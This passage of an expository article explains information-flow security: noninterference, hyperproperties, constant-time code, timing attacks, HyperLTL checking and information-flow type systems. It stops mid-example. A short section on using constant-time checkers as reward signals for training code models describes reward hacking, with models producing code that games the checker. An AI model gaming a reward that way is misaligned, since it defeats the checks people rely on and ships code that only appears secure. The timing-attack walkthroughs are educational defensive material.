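# Checking that code keeps secrets: noninterference, information flow and constant-time code

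## Why secrecy is a claim about pairs of runs

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that studies what an observer can learn about a program's secret data by watching the program run. The secret might be a password, a cryptographic key or a patient's file. The observer might be a user who reads the output, a stranger who times the replies over a network, or another program on the same processor. The field's central guarantee is noninterference, which means that the secret has no effect on anything the observer sees. If someone ran the program again with only the secret changed, the observer could not tell. Researchers have worked on checking this guarantee since the early 1980s, and developers of cryptographic software rely on a version of it called "constant-time code". Now that AI models write a good deal of software, a possible new use for the checking tools is to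 score a model's code during training.

The guarantee is awkward to check because it is about how runs compare with each other, while testers usually look at one run at a time.

### A comparison that stops early

Many programs contain some form of this function, which checks a guess against a stored secret:

```
matches(secret, guess):
    if length(secret) != length(guess): return no
    for each position k:
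        if secret[k] != guess[k]: return no
    return yes
```

The function correctly returns "yes" exactly when the two strings are equal, and it stops at the first mismatch because nothing later could change the answer. But stopping early reveals the secret through the running time. A worked example in Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* counts one unit of time for each comparison and nothing for any other operation. If the secret is "oops", the guess "aaa" takes one unit and "aaaa" takes two, which reveals the length. The attacker then changes the first letter until the time rises to three units, at "oaaa", and then the second letter until it rises to four, at "ooaa". With 26 letters to try in each of four positions, the attacker needs at most 104 guesses once the length is known, compared with up to 456,976 for a blind search.

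Now take two runs with the same guess and different secrets.

| Stored secret | Guess | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| oops | oaaa | no | 3 units |
| keys | oaaa | no | 2 units |

Each row looks fine by itself, because the answer is right and neither two nor three units is a suspicious time for comparing short strings. A tester could check the function's answers for a million secrets and never find an error. The leak shows up only when someone compares the rows and sees that the guess and the answer are the same but the times differ, so the time must depend on the secret.

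Microsoft's Xbox 360 had this flaw. At start-up it compared a 16-byte check value byte by byte, and according to MITRE's *TID-330*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, the timing for a right byte and a wrong byte differed by about 2,200 microseconds. An attacker who measured this difference could guess the value one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 tries (16 bytes with 256 possible values each), instead of searching 2^128 possible values.

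Programmers still make this mistake. Spring's *Timing Attack via Non-Constant-Time Comparison of Sensitive Values* (2026) lists several parts of Spring Security, a Java framework for logins and access control, that compared password hashes or access tokens with ordinary string equality. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026) records the same mistake in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. According to both advisories, an attacker would need a very large number of requests, and irregular network delays make the timing hard to measure. A checker can therefore find a real leak without measuring how easily an attacker could exploit it.

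### Traces, hyperproperties and noninterference

A trace is the record of one execution of a program, as a sequence of states or events. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces. A program has the property if all its traces belong to the set. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file. Whether a trace follows this rule doesn't depend on any other trace, so a single trace that breaks it is enough to show that the program lacks the property.

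Some requirements do not work like this. Take the rule that the mean response time over all executions must be under one second. A slow run may be perfectly acceptable if the other runs are fast, so nobody can judge it alone. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on a program's whole set of traces. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Where *T* is the set of a program's traces, the program has trace property *P* if *T* ⊆ *P*, and it has hyperproperty *H* if *T* ∈ *H*. (The hyperproperties fall into classes, some much easier to check than others.)

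The table above shows that freedom from timing leaks is not a trace property. Suppose some set *P* of traces separated the leaking programs from the safe ones. A program that pads every reply to three units leaks nothing through its timing and can produce the "oops" row, so *P* must contain that row. A program that pads every reply to two units is also safe and can produce the "keys" row, so *P* must contain that row too. Every other trace of the early-stopping function could also come from some safe program, so *P* must contain them all. The leaking function therefore passes, which contradicts the assumption that *P* separates leaking programs from safe ones.

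To state the requirement properly, someone has to label the data. Public data is what the observer may see, and secret data is what the observer must not learn. Older papers write "low" and "high", after the clearances of military users. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the original definition of noninterference for a machine with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their formal test takes any sequence of commands *w*, deletes every command that came from group *G*, and runs the machine again. For every user *u* in the other group, the output must be the same:

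out(*u*, *w*) = out(*u*, *w* without the commands of *G*)

Here too we compare two runs, one of them usually hypothetical. For a single program, the usual version uses inputs instead of commands. If the secret inputs change while the public inputs stay fixed, everything a public observer sees must stay the same.

Which leaks the definition covers depends on what "sees" includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function captured all the information the system gives its users, and they did not try to describe other ways of getting it. If "out" includes the comparison function's answer but not its running time, the definition does not cover the leak in the table.

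The login's answer also depends on the secret, and it has to, because a login that replied the same way to right and wrong passwords would be useless. Read literally, noninterference therefore forbids every password check. Practical policies permit such checks through declassification, a deliberate and marked release of information derived from a secret. In the running example, the programmer means to release the yes or no, but not the position of the first mismatch.

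### From clocks to leakage models

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* made timing a serious concern for cryptography by showing how to find an entire secret key from total running times. Encryption schemes such as RSA raise a number to a secret power. A simple implementation goes through the bits of the exponent and does an extra multiplication for each 1. The attacker collects total times for many known inputs, guesses the next bit, works out how long the matching step should have taken on each input, and subtracts that from the total. The spread of the totals shrinks if the guess is right, because subtracting removes real variation, and grows if it is wrong, because subtracting adds unrelated variation. In Kocher's test on a 120-MHz Pentium, with 250 timings per attempt, subtracting a correct step left a smaller spread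 than subtracting an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, about 88%. Random delays are a weak defence because the attacker can average them away. The number of measurements needed grows roughly with the square of the noise, and in Kocher's example a random delay with a standard deviation of one second only raises it from a thousand to ten million.

Running time is hard to prove theorems about because it depends on the processor, the state of its caches and whatever else the machine is doing. Researchers therefore use a leakage model instead, which is a stated list of what they assume an observer sees. Each step of the program adds its observations to a record, and the proof is about that record. *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) sets out several such models. In the one that exposes the least, the observer sees only the number of steps.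 Others expose the outcome of every branch, every memory address the program accesses, or both. One also exposes the size of the operands in operations such as division.

Addresses are on the list because of caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a two-line program that reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker chose. The second read is fast only if both addresses fall in the same cache block. If blocks are 32 bytes long, an attacker who varies the chosen address can learn all but the lowest five bits of the secret address.

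Reineke treats a leakage model as a contract between software and hardware. If a program's record under the contract does not depend on secrets, and the processor exposes nothing beyond the contract, then the program does not leak its secrets on that processor. A verdict of "secure" therefore depends on what the contract lists. Multiplying by a secret number is harmless on some chips but leaks on those with a shortcut for multiplication by zero. A program that branches on a secret passes the check under a contract that lists addresses and multiplication operands but not branches, although most simple pipelined processors would reveal which branch it took.

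The list that most cryptographic programmers work with gives the constant-time policy: no branch, no memory address and no variable-time instruction may depend on a secret. (Some definitions stop at branches and addresses.) Write Leak(*p*, *s*) for the record that a program produces on public input *p* and secret *s*. The policy is then that, for every public input *p* and all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

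Leak(*p*, *s*₁) = Leak(*p*, *s*₂)

Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, define constant time over pairs of inputs that agree in their public part. If a message is secret but its length is public, for instance, any two messages of equal length form a pair. For deterministic programs, *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) instead requires the leakage trace to be a function of the public inputs. The two definitions are equivalent, since a trace that never changes with the secret input *s* is some function *f*(*p*) of the public input *p*. The second definition also suggests a method of proof. Someone who can write down *f* in advance can compare each run with *f*(*p*) without considering pairs, and must then prove that the two match for every run.

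With the guess "oaaa", the early-stopping comparison produces the branch record "lengths equal, match, mismatch" for the secret "oops" and "lengths equal, mismatch" for the secret "keys". The records differ, so this one pair of runs shows that the function breaks the policy, without any timing measurements. To confirm the policy by brute force, a tester would have to try all 2^128 secrets for a single guess at a 16-byte value.

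### Code that complies

The usual repair for the comparison is to look at every byte and keep a running note of any difference:

```
diff = 0
for each position k:
    diff = diff | (secret[k] ^ guess[k])
return (diff == 0)
```

The operator `^` (exclusive or) gives zero only when the two bytes are equal, and `|` (or) keeps any 1 bit already set in `diff`. The loop runs to the end whatever the bytes are.

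Programs also have to choose between values on the basis of a secret bit, and an ordinary "if" would put that bit into the branch record. The standard substitute is a branch-free "select" with a bitmask. To get *y* when the secret bit *b* is 1 and *x* when it is 0:

```
mask   = 0 - b
result = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask)
```

On nearly all computers, 0 − 1 is a word of all 1 bits. So if *b* is 1, `y & mask` is *y* and `x & ~mask` is zero, and the result is *y*. If *b* is 0, the mask is all zeros and the result is *x*. The processor carries out the same instructions in both cases. In the exponentiation that Kocher attacked, a programmer can do the extra multiplication every time and then select either the product or the unmultiplied value. For a table with a secret index, the code reads every entry in a fixed order and selects the one it needs. These methods are slower. One branch-free exponentiation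 that Intel describes uses 3 multiplications per exponent bit instead of an average of 1.5. A compiler may also turn a select back into a branch, so branch-free source code doesn't guarantee branch-free machine code.

Constant-time code does not necessarily run for a constant length of time. *Constant-Time Code* (Pornin, 2025) calls the term technically incorrect but keeps it because no better one is widely used, and Barthe and colleagues point out that the formal definition involves no reasoning about execution time. The repaired comparison takes longer on a thousand bytes than on sixteen, which is fine if the length is public but breaks the policy if the length is secret. A program that branches on a secret into two equally long paths may take the same time on both, yet it still violates the rule. The rule therefore excludes some harmless code, but programmers can check it without knowing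 the processor in detail. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of rival meanings of "constant time", finds that the plain ban on secret-dependent branches and addresses is still the de facto standard.

### Verifier rewards

A check like this can also produce a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several candidate programs for a task and a scorer rates them. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make programs like the high scorers more likely, and often repeats this many thousands of times. When the scorer is a program and not a person, the score is called a verifier reward. The scorer must use little compute because it runs on every attempt, and it must be accurate because false alarms penalise good code and missed leaks reward bad code. Training favours whatever raises the score, so the scorer must also be hard to exploit through reward hacking, which means raising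 the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Ordinary unit tests give full marks to both the early-stopping comparison and the repaired one. A constant-time checker distinguishes them, but it would also pass a function that ignores the secret and always answers "no", or one whose author had labelled the password as public.

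## What theory says about which guarantees can be checked

A scorer that runs a program almost always sees only some of its traces. Whether those traces can settle if a guarantee holds depends on the guarantee's logical form. Noninterference has several versions that sound alike in English, but a single pair of bad runs can refute one of them, while no number of bad runs can refute another.

### Three versions of noninterference

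A system with trace set *T* satisfies the hyperproperty *H* when *T* ∈ *H*. In Clarkson and Schneider's framework all traces are infinite, so the trace of a program that stops repeats its last state forever. Trace properties are a special case, because the trace property *P* corresponds to the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of *P*.

Write secret(*t*) for the sequence of secret inputs in a trace *t*, and public(*t*) for its sequence of public inputs and outputs. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference then becomes:

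for every *t* in *T* there is a *t*′ in *T* such that secret(*t*′) is empty and public(*t*′) = public(*t*)

This restates their deletion test for traces. They had deterministic machines in mind, so the full definition also requires *T* to come from one.

Many systems are not deterministic. Threads may run in a different order each time, or a specification may leave a choice open. Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference, from the 1980s, covers these:

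for all *t*₁ and *t*₂ in *T* there is a *t*₃ in *T* such that secret(*t*₃) = secret(*t*₁) and public(*t*₃) = public(*t*₂)

Every secret input that can occur must be compatible with every public behaviour that can occur, so someone who watches the public events of *t*₂ can't rule out the secret inputs of *t*₁.

Observational determinism is stricter about randomness:

for all *t* and *t*′ in *T*, if *t* and *t*′ look the same to a public observer at the start, they look the same throughout

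The constant-time policy has this form. The observer sees the public input at the start and the leakage record afterwards.

Neither generalized noninterference nor observational determinism implies the other. A program that ignores its secret and prints a random bit satisfies generalized noninterference, since every secret can occur with either output, but it fails observational determinism, because two runs can print different bits. A system whose secret always equals its public input and whose output is constant satisfies observational determinism but fails generalized noninterference, because no run combines secret 0 with public input 1. *MGHyper*, by Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans, presents a tool that searches for small sets of traces with given properties. The tool confirmed in under 0.05 seconds that none of several versions of observational determinism implies generalized noninterference.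 The implication does hold if all inputs arrive at the start and the system accepts every combination of them. For any two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂, there is then a run with *t*₁'s secret and *t*₂'s public input, and by observational determinism its public events match those of *t*₂.

The claim "this system has noninterference" is incomplete without the definition used. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, compared the specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to work out what each proof means for security.

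### What observed runs can refute

A violation of an ordinary safety property shows up in a finite prefix of one trace, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, a program that must not write to the network after reading a file breaks that rule as soon as it does so. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to hyperproperties by replacing the single prefix with a finite set *M* of finite prefixes. A system extends *M* if every prefix in *M* is the beginning of one of the system's traces, though the system may have other traces as well. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every system that violates it extends some *M* that no satisfying system extends. If an *M* with at most *k* prefixes is always enough, the hyperproperty is *k*-safety.

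Observational determinism is a 2-safety property, so two runs can refute it, as the early-stopping string comparison shows. On the guess "oaaa", its branch records for the secrets "oops" and "keys" differ at the second entry. Continuing either run can't change its second entry, and further runs only add traces to *T*, so the function violates observational determinism whatever else it does.

No finite set of observations can refute generalized noninterference. Even if a tester runs a nondeterministic program a thousand times and the output always equals the secret bit, the program may still satisfy the policy. The definition requires only that some trace combines secret 0 with output 1 and that another combines secret 1 with output 0. The tester hasn't seen either, but the program might produce both in later runs, under some rare ordering of its threads. More generally, any finite set *M*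 of observations can be extended to the set of all conceivable traces, which satisfies generalized noninterference because it contains every *t*₃ the definition could require. *M* is therefore consistent with a system that satisfies the policy.

Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperliveness for hyperproperties like this, where every finite observation extends to some satisfying system. A limit on mean response time is another example, since adding enough fast runs can bring the mean under the limit however many slow runs have been observed. They also prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property, so a policy may have one part that tests can refute and another that they can't.

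Generalized noninterference is also a weak guarantee. A program that prints its secret bit 999 times out of 1,000 and the opposite bit otherwise satisfies it, because either output is possible with either secret. Probabilistic noninterference rules out such programs by requiring each public trace to be equally probable from any two starting states that look alike to the observer. Clarkson and Schneider show that this is a safety hyperproperty if the system has finitely many states. However, their traces include the transition probabilities, which a tester who sees only outputs has to estimate.

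Generalized noninterference is hard to check because the tester doesn't know what else the program might do on the same inputs. A deterministic program can do only one thing, so this difficulty disappears. Among deterministic machines, even Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which contains a "there is", becomes a safety hyperproperty. The bad pair is a run with secret inputs and a run without them that has the same public inputs but different public outputs. Cryptographic code is usually deterministic once its random numbers count as inputs, so two runs can prove a leak.

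### What passing runs can confirm

No finite set of passing runs can confirm that a program satisfies observational determinism if the tester knows nothing else about the program. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* for every policy whose only quantifiers are "for all traces", unless the policy is trivially true. Every nontrivial policy of this kind has some group of traces that violates it. Adding that group to the runs observed so far gives a system that could have produced all the observations but still breaks the policy. A similar argument covers generalized noninterference, except that the added traces are one with a new secret input and one with a new public output, and the system lacks the trace that combines them.

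The argument assumes that the program may have traces the tester hasn't seen. If a tester has run a deterministic program to completion on every possible input, the observed set is *T* itself, which settles the question. This is practical for a 16-bit secret and a few fixed public inputs, at 65,536 runs per public input, but infeasible for a 128-bit key. For a nondeterministic program, testing every input is not enough, because the tester needs to observe every run that each input can produce.

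A scorer based on test runs can therefore detect a leak but can't rule one out. If two runs differ only in their secret inputs and an attacker could observe a difference between them, that justifies a penalty with no further evidence. A pass only means that none of the tested pairs revealed a leak.

### Two runs as one run of two copies

To confirm a policy for all inputs, someone has to prove it. Most proof tools deal with trace properties, but Clarkson and Schneider show that this is no obstacle for *k*-safety. Let *S*ᵏ be the system that runs *k* copies of *S* side by side. Each state of *S*ᵏ is a tuple of *k* states, one from each copy, and its traces cover every choice of *k* traces of *S*. The theorem is that for every *k*-safety hyperproperty *H* there is an ordinary safety property *P* such that

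*S* satisfies *H* if and only if *S*ᵏ satisfies *P*

The proof constructs *P*:

1. Collect every bad set *M* for *H*, each with at most *k* finite traces.
2. Zip each *M* into one finite trace of tuples, whose first entry holds the first states of all the traces in *M*, and so on. (If *M* has fewer than *k* traces, repeat one.)
3. Let *P* be the set of all traces of tuples that do not begin with a zipped bad set.

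If *S* violates *H*, then *S* extends some bad *M*, so some trace of *S*ᵏ begins with the zipped *M* and is not in *P*. Conversely, if some trace of *S*ᵏ is not in *P*, unzipping it gives runs of *S* that together violate *H*.

For the string comparison, *k* is 2 and *P* is the condition that if the two guesses are equal at the start, the two branch records agree at every step. The trace that pairs "oops" with "keys" violates *P* at its second entry, (match, mismatch). A verifier can now look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out such entries. Relational verifiers do this on program text by building a product program.

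The drawback is that the *k*-fold product of a system with *n* states can have *n*ᵏ states. The theorem also doesn't cover some safety hyperproperties. Suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, and the policy is that it must never output all *k*, even across different runs. Showing a violation may take *k* runs, so if the policy has to hold for every *k*, no fixed number of copies is enough.

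### When a correct implementation breaks the policy

A specification often leaves choices open, and a programmer, compiler or scheduler settles them later. Computer scientists call this refinement. The refined system keeps only some of the specified traces. Refinement can't break a trace property, because if all the specified traces had the property, so do the ones that remain.

Refinement can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that freely chooses on each run whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever *h* is, so the system satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". A refinement that always outputs *h* does nothing the specification forbids, but it reveals the secret on every run.

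Refinement preserves hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if *T* satisfies the policy, so does every system whose traces are a subset of *T*'s. These include all safety hyperproperties, such as observational determinism. Refinement can break generalized noninterference, because dropping *t*₃ removes the trace that the policy requires for *t*₁ and *t*₂. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) discusses almost the same program and points out that it might be acceptable if the choices make both outputs equally likely, but that an adversary who can influence the choices could exploit it. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* proposes a different notion of refinement, "pop-refinement", in which a specification is a condition on whole programs. Each step narrows the set of acceptable programs, so a hyperproperty in the original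 specification still holds at the end.

Observational determinism is guaranteed to survive only changes that remove traces. A compiler that turns a branch-free select into a branch adds an entry to the leakage record that no trace of the source program contains. So the machine code is not a refinement of the source in this sense, and a proof about the source doesn't carry over to it.

### HyperLTL and the cost of checking

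To automate the checking, a tool needs the policy in a formal language. The best-known one is HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced in the 2014 paper. It extends linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe one trace with operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). HyperLTL adds names for traces, so that a formula can compare them. With one public input bit and one observable output bit, observational determinism is:

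```
∀π. ∀π′. (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (out_π ↔ out_π′)
```

In words, for any two traces π and π′, if the public inputs agree at the start, the outputs agree at every step. Generalized noninterference needs the prefix ∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″, and the switch from "for all" to "there exists" greatly increases the computation needed to check it.

The language can also express declassification. For a password checker, Clarkson and colleagues add a condition on the left of the arrow that the two traces also agree, at the next step, on whether the entered password is correct. The formula then doesn't compare a run that accepts the password with one that rejects it, so the program may reveal the answer. Two rejecting runs must still look the same, which rules out revealing the position of the first mismatch.

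As with Goguen and Meseguer's definition, what observational determinism guarantees depends on what "out" includes. Clarkson and colleagues give a loop that counts a secret number down to zero and prints nothing. The loop satisfies observational determinism, although anyone who times it can estimate the number.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) surveys how hard it is to determine whether some set of traces satisfies a HyperLTL formula, whether a given finite system satisfies it (model checking), and whether a monitor (a program that watches runs as they happen) can reach a verdict on it.

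| Form of the policy | Example | Satisfiability | Model checking, by size of the system | Monitoring an open-ended series of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For all" only | Observational determinism | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete | Finds violations only |
| "For all", then "there exists" | Generalized noninterference | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete | Hardly ever possible |
| Each further switch | | Undecidable | One more exponential | Hardly ever possible |

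NL problems need very little memory and have polynomial-time algorithms. PSPACE problems need polynomial memory, but the known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Satisfiability matters mostly to people who write policies. To check whether policy *A* implies policy *B*, they can ask whether any system satisfies *A* and violates *B*. If both policies use only "for all" quantifiers, this question is decidable, though deciding it can take exponential memory.

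Model checking is always decidable. Finkbeiner describes a basic algorithm that turns the body of the formula into an automaton that reads several traces at once, combines it with the system, and removes the quantifiers from the inside out. At each switch between "for all" and "there exists", the algorithm must complement the automaton, which means building one that accepts exactly what the old one rejected. The new automaton can be exponentially larger.

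Observational determinism can be harder to check than it looks in the table, because the table measures computation against the number of states, and every extra bit of memory can double that number. A program that holds an arbitrary 128-bit key has at least 2^128 possible starting states. Clarkson and colleagues called their 2014 algorithm "impractical for real-world programs".

*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) describes a model checker that ran on 120 published benchmarks on a laptop, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and left seven undecided. Other tools decided four of the seven. The remaining three have between 10^26 and 10^30 reachable states once the checker combines the copies of the system. The benchmarks are models, however, not production code. One family describes threads that compare a secret PIN with a changing mask and can leak the result through the order in which they run.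 OmegaHyper took 3.1 seconds to find the leak in the largest version, which has a PIN of only four bits.

Several of the rival tools are bounded model checkers, which follow the system only for a fixed number of steps. They are good at finding short violations in very large models, and all four benchmarks that they decided and OmegaHyper didn't were large models with short violations. But they seldom prove that no violation exists. Pacheco counts 37 benchmarks that OmegaHyper decided and no bounded tool did, and 34 of these needed such a proof.

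HyperLTL also compares traces in lockstep, the fifth step of one with the fifth step of the other. Two runs that print the same text at different speeds count as different, which is wrong if the observer has no clock. Asynchronous HyperLTL lets a formula vary the relative speed of the traces. Earlier work showed that this makes model checking undecidable, and *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) proves that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding which statements of second-order arithmetic are true, which is far harder than deciding whether a program halts. The constant-time policy doesn't need asynchronous comparison, because it requires the leakage records to match entry by entry.

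### Monitors

A monitor for a "for all" policy can detect a violation but can never confirm that the policy holds, for the reason given above. It also has to keep records of earlier runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues note that if all runs must show the same sequence of events, the monitor can store the first run and compare every later one with it. If only runs with equal public inputs must match, it needs a record for each public input that has occurred. A monitor for constant-time code needs these separate records.

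A monitor usually can't reach a verdict on policies with "there exists". In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) consider a policy that requires every execution to have a partner, meaning a different execution in which a certain event happens at the same positions. A monitor can't report a violation, because a missing partner may still arrive, and it can't report that the policy holds, because the next execution may have no partner. They also prove a general result for policies of the form "for every execution there is an execution such that *F* holds between the two at every step". No monitor can ever reach a verdict on such a policy if and only if *F* meets two conditions. The first is that *F* can fail when an execution is its own partner, and the second is that whatever one execution does at a step, a partner could do something that satisfies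 *F*.

A monitor can get round this limit if it has more than a stream of runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues fix the number of runs in advance, so the monitor can search all of them for the missing partner. Stucki and colleagues let the monitor analyse the program's code as well as its runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) separates the traces a monitor observes from those a generator constructs. In one example, replacing an observed trace with a constructed one puts an otherwise unmonitorable policy into a form whose monitorability the paper characterises.

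### Runs that never end

A program can also reveal a secret by failing to stop. Many definitions of noninterference, called termination-insensitive, ignore this because they compare only final states. They require that if two starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂ agree on public data, and the program's runs from them end in *s*₁′ and *s*₂′ respectively, then *s*₁′ and *s*₂′ also agree on public data. If either run never ends, the condition holds automatically.

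A program that hangs when its secret bit is 1 and stops when it is 0 therefore passes. One bit may seem a tolerable loss, but a program that prints as it goes can reveal much more:

```
for i = 0, 1, 2, ..., 65535:
    print i
    if i == secret: loop forever
```

The last number the program prints is the 16-bit secret. No run ever ends, so a definition that compares final states has nothing to compare and accepts the program. Some definitions compare output during the run but treat two sequences as equal when one is the beginning of the other, so they accept it too. Leaking a secret this way is slow, taking up to 2ⁿ lines of output for an *n*-bit secret, so it threatens PINs more than cryptographic keys.

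The termination-sensitive version requires that either both runs end with equal public data or neither ends. Clarkson and Schneider show that this is no longer a safety hyperproperty. If one run has stopped and the other is still going after an hour, the second may still stop a minute later with the same public data. Two finite runs are therefore not always enough to show that a program violates this definition, as they are for the weaker one.

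Constant-time checking avoids this dilemma because the leakage record includes branches. When the loop above runs with two different secrets, the test `i == secret` has different outcomes after finitely many steps, and the records differ from that point on, whether or not either run ends.

### One run in place of two

Practical checkers often examine single traces instead of comparing runs. They use a condition *Q* strong enough that if every trace of a program satisfies it, the program meets the two-run guarantee and keeps its secrets. Boudol's *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Property* (2009) takes this approach.

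The obvious check marks every secret input and every result computed from marked data, and forbids any branch, memory address or variable-time instruction that depends on marked data. For a deterministic program, this is enough to ensure that two runs with the same public input and different secrets leak the same information, provided one of them obeys the rule. The runs start at the same instruction and agree on all unmarked data. Suppose this is still true after some number of steps. If the next instruction is a branch, its condition is unmarked, so both runs go the same way. If it accesses memory, the address is unmarked, so both access the same place. If it computes something from unmarked data, both get the same result, and if it uses marked data, the result is marked and may differ. So the runs still agree on all unmarked data after the next step, and by induction their leakage records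 are identical. One clean run therefore covers every secret for its public input, which comparing runs on sampled secrets can't do, however many are sampled. It doesn't cover other public inputs, where the program may take a different path.

A type system checks the program text instead of a run, so it covers all inputs at once. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved that every program their typing rules accept satisfies a form of noninterference.

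Any fixed condition *Q* on plain traces that never passes a leaking program must raise false alarms. By the argument about padded replies, any set containing all the traces of safe programs also contains all the traces of the leaking string comparison. *Q* must therefore exclude some trace of a safe program, and it rejects that program. Choosing a different condition for each program, such as agreement with the function *f* from public inputs to leakage records, avoids false alarms, but someone has to find *f* first.

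Marks carry more information than a plain trace, but they still include some values that don't depend on the secret. For example, `x = secret ^ secret` always sets `x` to zero, so a branch on `x` reveals nothing. A checker that follows marks reports a violation anyway, because `x` was computed from a secret, and the programmer has to write `x = 0` for the code to pass.

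## Proofs by labelling data: information-flow type systems

Ordinary type systems prevent errors such as adding a number to a piece of text. In an information-flow type system, the types are labels such as secret and public, and the type checker looks for statements that could move secret data to a place labelled public.

### Denning's lattice

The idea is older than noninterference. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes systems with any finite set of labels, called security classes. The flow relation *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. Anything computed from data in both *A* and *B* gets the class *A* ⊕ *B*. For example, in a database of medical, financial and criminal records, the classes can be the eight subsets of {medical, financial, criminal}. A result computed from a medical and a financial record has the class {medical,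 financial}, and may go only into files whose class includes both.

Denning argues that the classes have to form a lattice, a partial order in which any two classes have a lowest class above them both and a highest class below them both. The flow relation must be transitive for the policy to be consistent. If a program may execute `b := a` and then `c := b`, it makes no sense to forbid `c := a`, which has the same effect on `c`. Transitivity also makes checking fast, because a sequence of statements is secure if each statement is secure by itself. The rest of this section uses only the smallest useful lattice, with public (L, for low) below secret (H, for high).

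The assignment `b := a` copies `a` into `b`, which Denning calls an explicit flow. The statement `if a = 0 then b := 0` doesn't copy `a`, but if `b` was 1 beforehand, its value afterwards shows whether `a` was 0. This is an implicit flow, and it happens even on runs that skip the assignment.

J. S. Fenton proposed a machine that catches implicit flows by labelling the program counter, which records which instruction comes next. When the machine enters a conditional, it saves the current label and combines it with the condition's label. It restores the saved label when it leaves. The machine checks every assignment inside the conditional against the program counter's label as well as the labels of the data, so the program may write only to secret variables under a secret condition.

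This works if each variable has a fixed label. It fails if the machine updates labels as it goes, as Fenton showed with this program:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start out public. If `a` is true, the machine skips the first assignment of `true`, so `c` stays false and public. The second condition is therefore public, and `b` becomes true with a public label. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, the machine skips the last assignment, and `b` stays false and public. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a` with a public label. The machine misses the flow because it updates labels only for the assignments it executes.

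A checker that reads the program text can check both branches, and Denning proposed doing this in the compiler. If violations are instead caught at run time, a program can send a message by deliberately triggering them for someone to find in the log. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), judged the procedure simple enough to add to most existing compilers. Denning's 1976 model excludes covert channels, such as a program's effect on system load, and therefore excludes timing leaks.

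### The rules of Volpano, Smith and Irvine

Denning gave only informal arguments that certified programs are secure. Two later proofs compared the analysis with a machine that tags every value according to Denning's own rules, so a mistake in the rules would have gone unnoticed. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, Volpano, Smith and Irvine used an ordinary description of how programs run and recast Denning's conditions as typing rules.

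An expression has type τ if none of its variables has a label above τ. A command has type "τ cmd" if every variable it assigns to has label τ or higher. So an H cmd writes only to secret variables.

| Command | The rule requires | Type of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | *x* has label τ and *e* has type τ | τ cmd |
| `c1; c2` | both commands are τ cmd | τ cmd |
| `if e then c1 else c2` | *e* has type τ and both branches are τ cmd | τ cmd |
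| `while e do c` | *e* has type τ and *c* is τ cmd | τ cmd |

The types don't have to match from the start. The checker may raise an expression from L to H, because treating public data as secret does no harm. It may also lower a command from H cmd to L cmd, because a command that writes only to secret variables is safe wherever writing to public ones is also allowed. The command type serves the same purpose as Fenton's program-counter label, since a branch under a secret condition has to be an H cmd.

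Here is a short program in which `x` and `y` are secret and `z` is public:

```
z := 5;
if x = 1 then y := z else y := 0
```

1. The constant 5 can have any type, so `z := 5` is an L cmd.
2. In `y := z`, the checker raises `z` from L to H to match `y`, and the assignment is an H cmd.
3. `y := 0` is also an H cmd.
4. The condition `x = 1` has type H. It matches both branches, so the conditional is an H cmd.
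5. The sequence joins an L cmd and an H cmd. The checker lowers the second, and the whole program is an L cmd.

The checker accepts the program. If `y` is public instead, both assignments to `y` become L cmds, while the condition still has type H. The conditional rule needs a single τ for the condition and both branches. τ can't be H because the checker can't raise an L cmd to an H cmd, and it can't be L because the checker can't lower a secret expression to L. The checker therefore rejects the program.

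The early-stopping comparison runs into the same rule. In this small language it looks like this, where `n` is the public length:

```
same := 1; k := 0;
while k < n and same = 1 do
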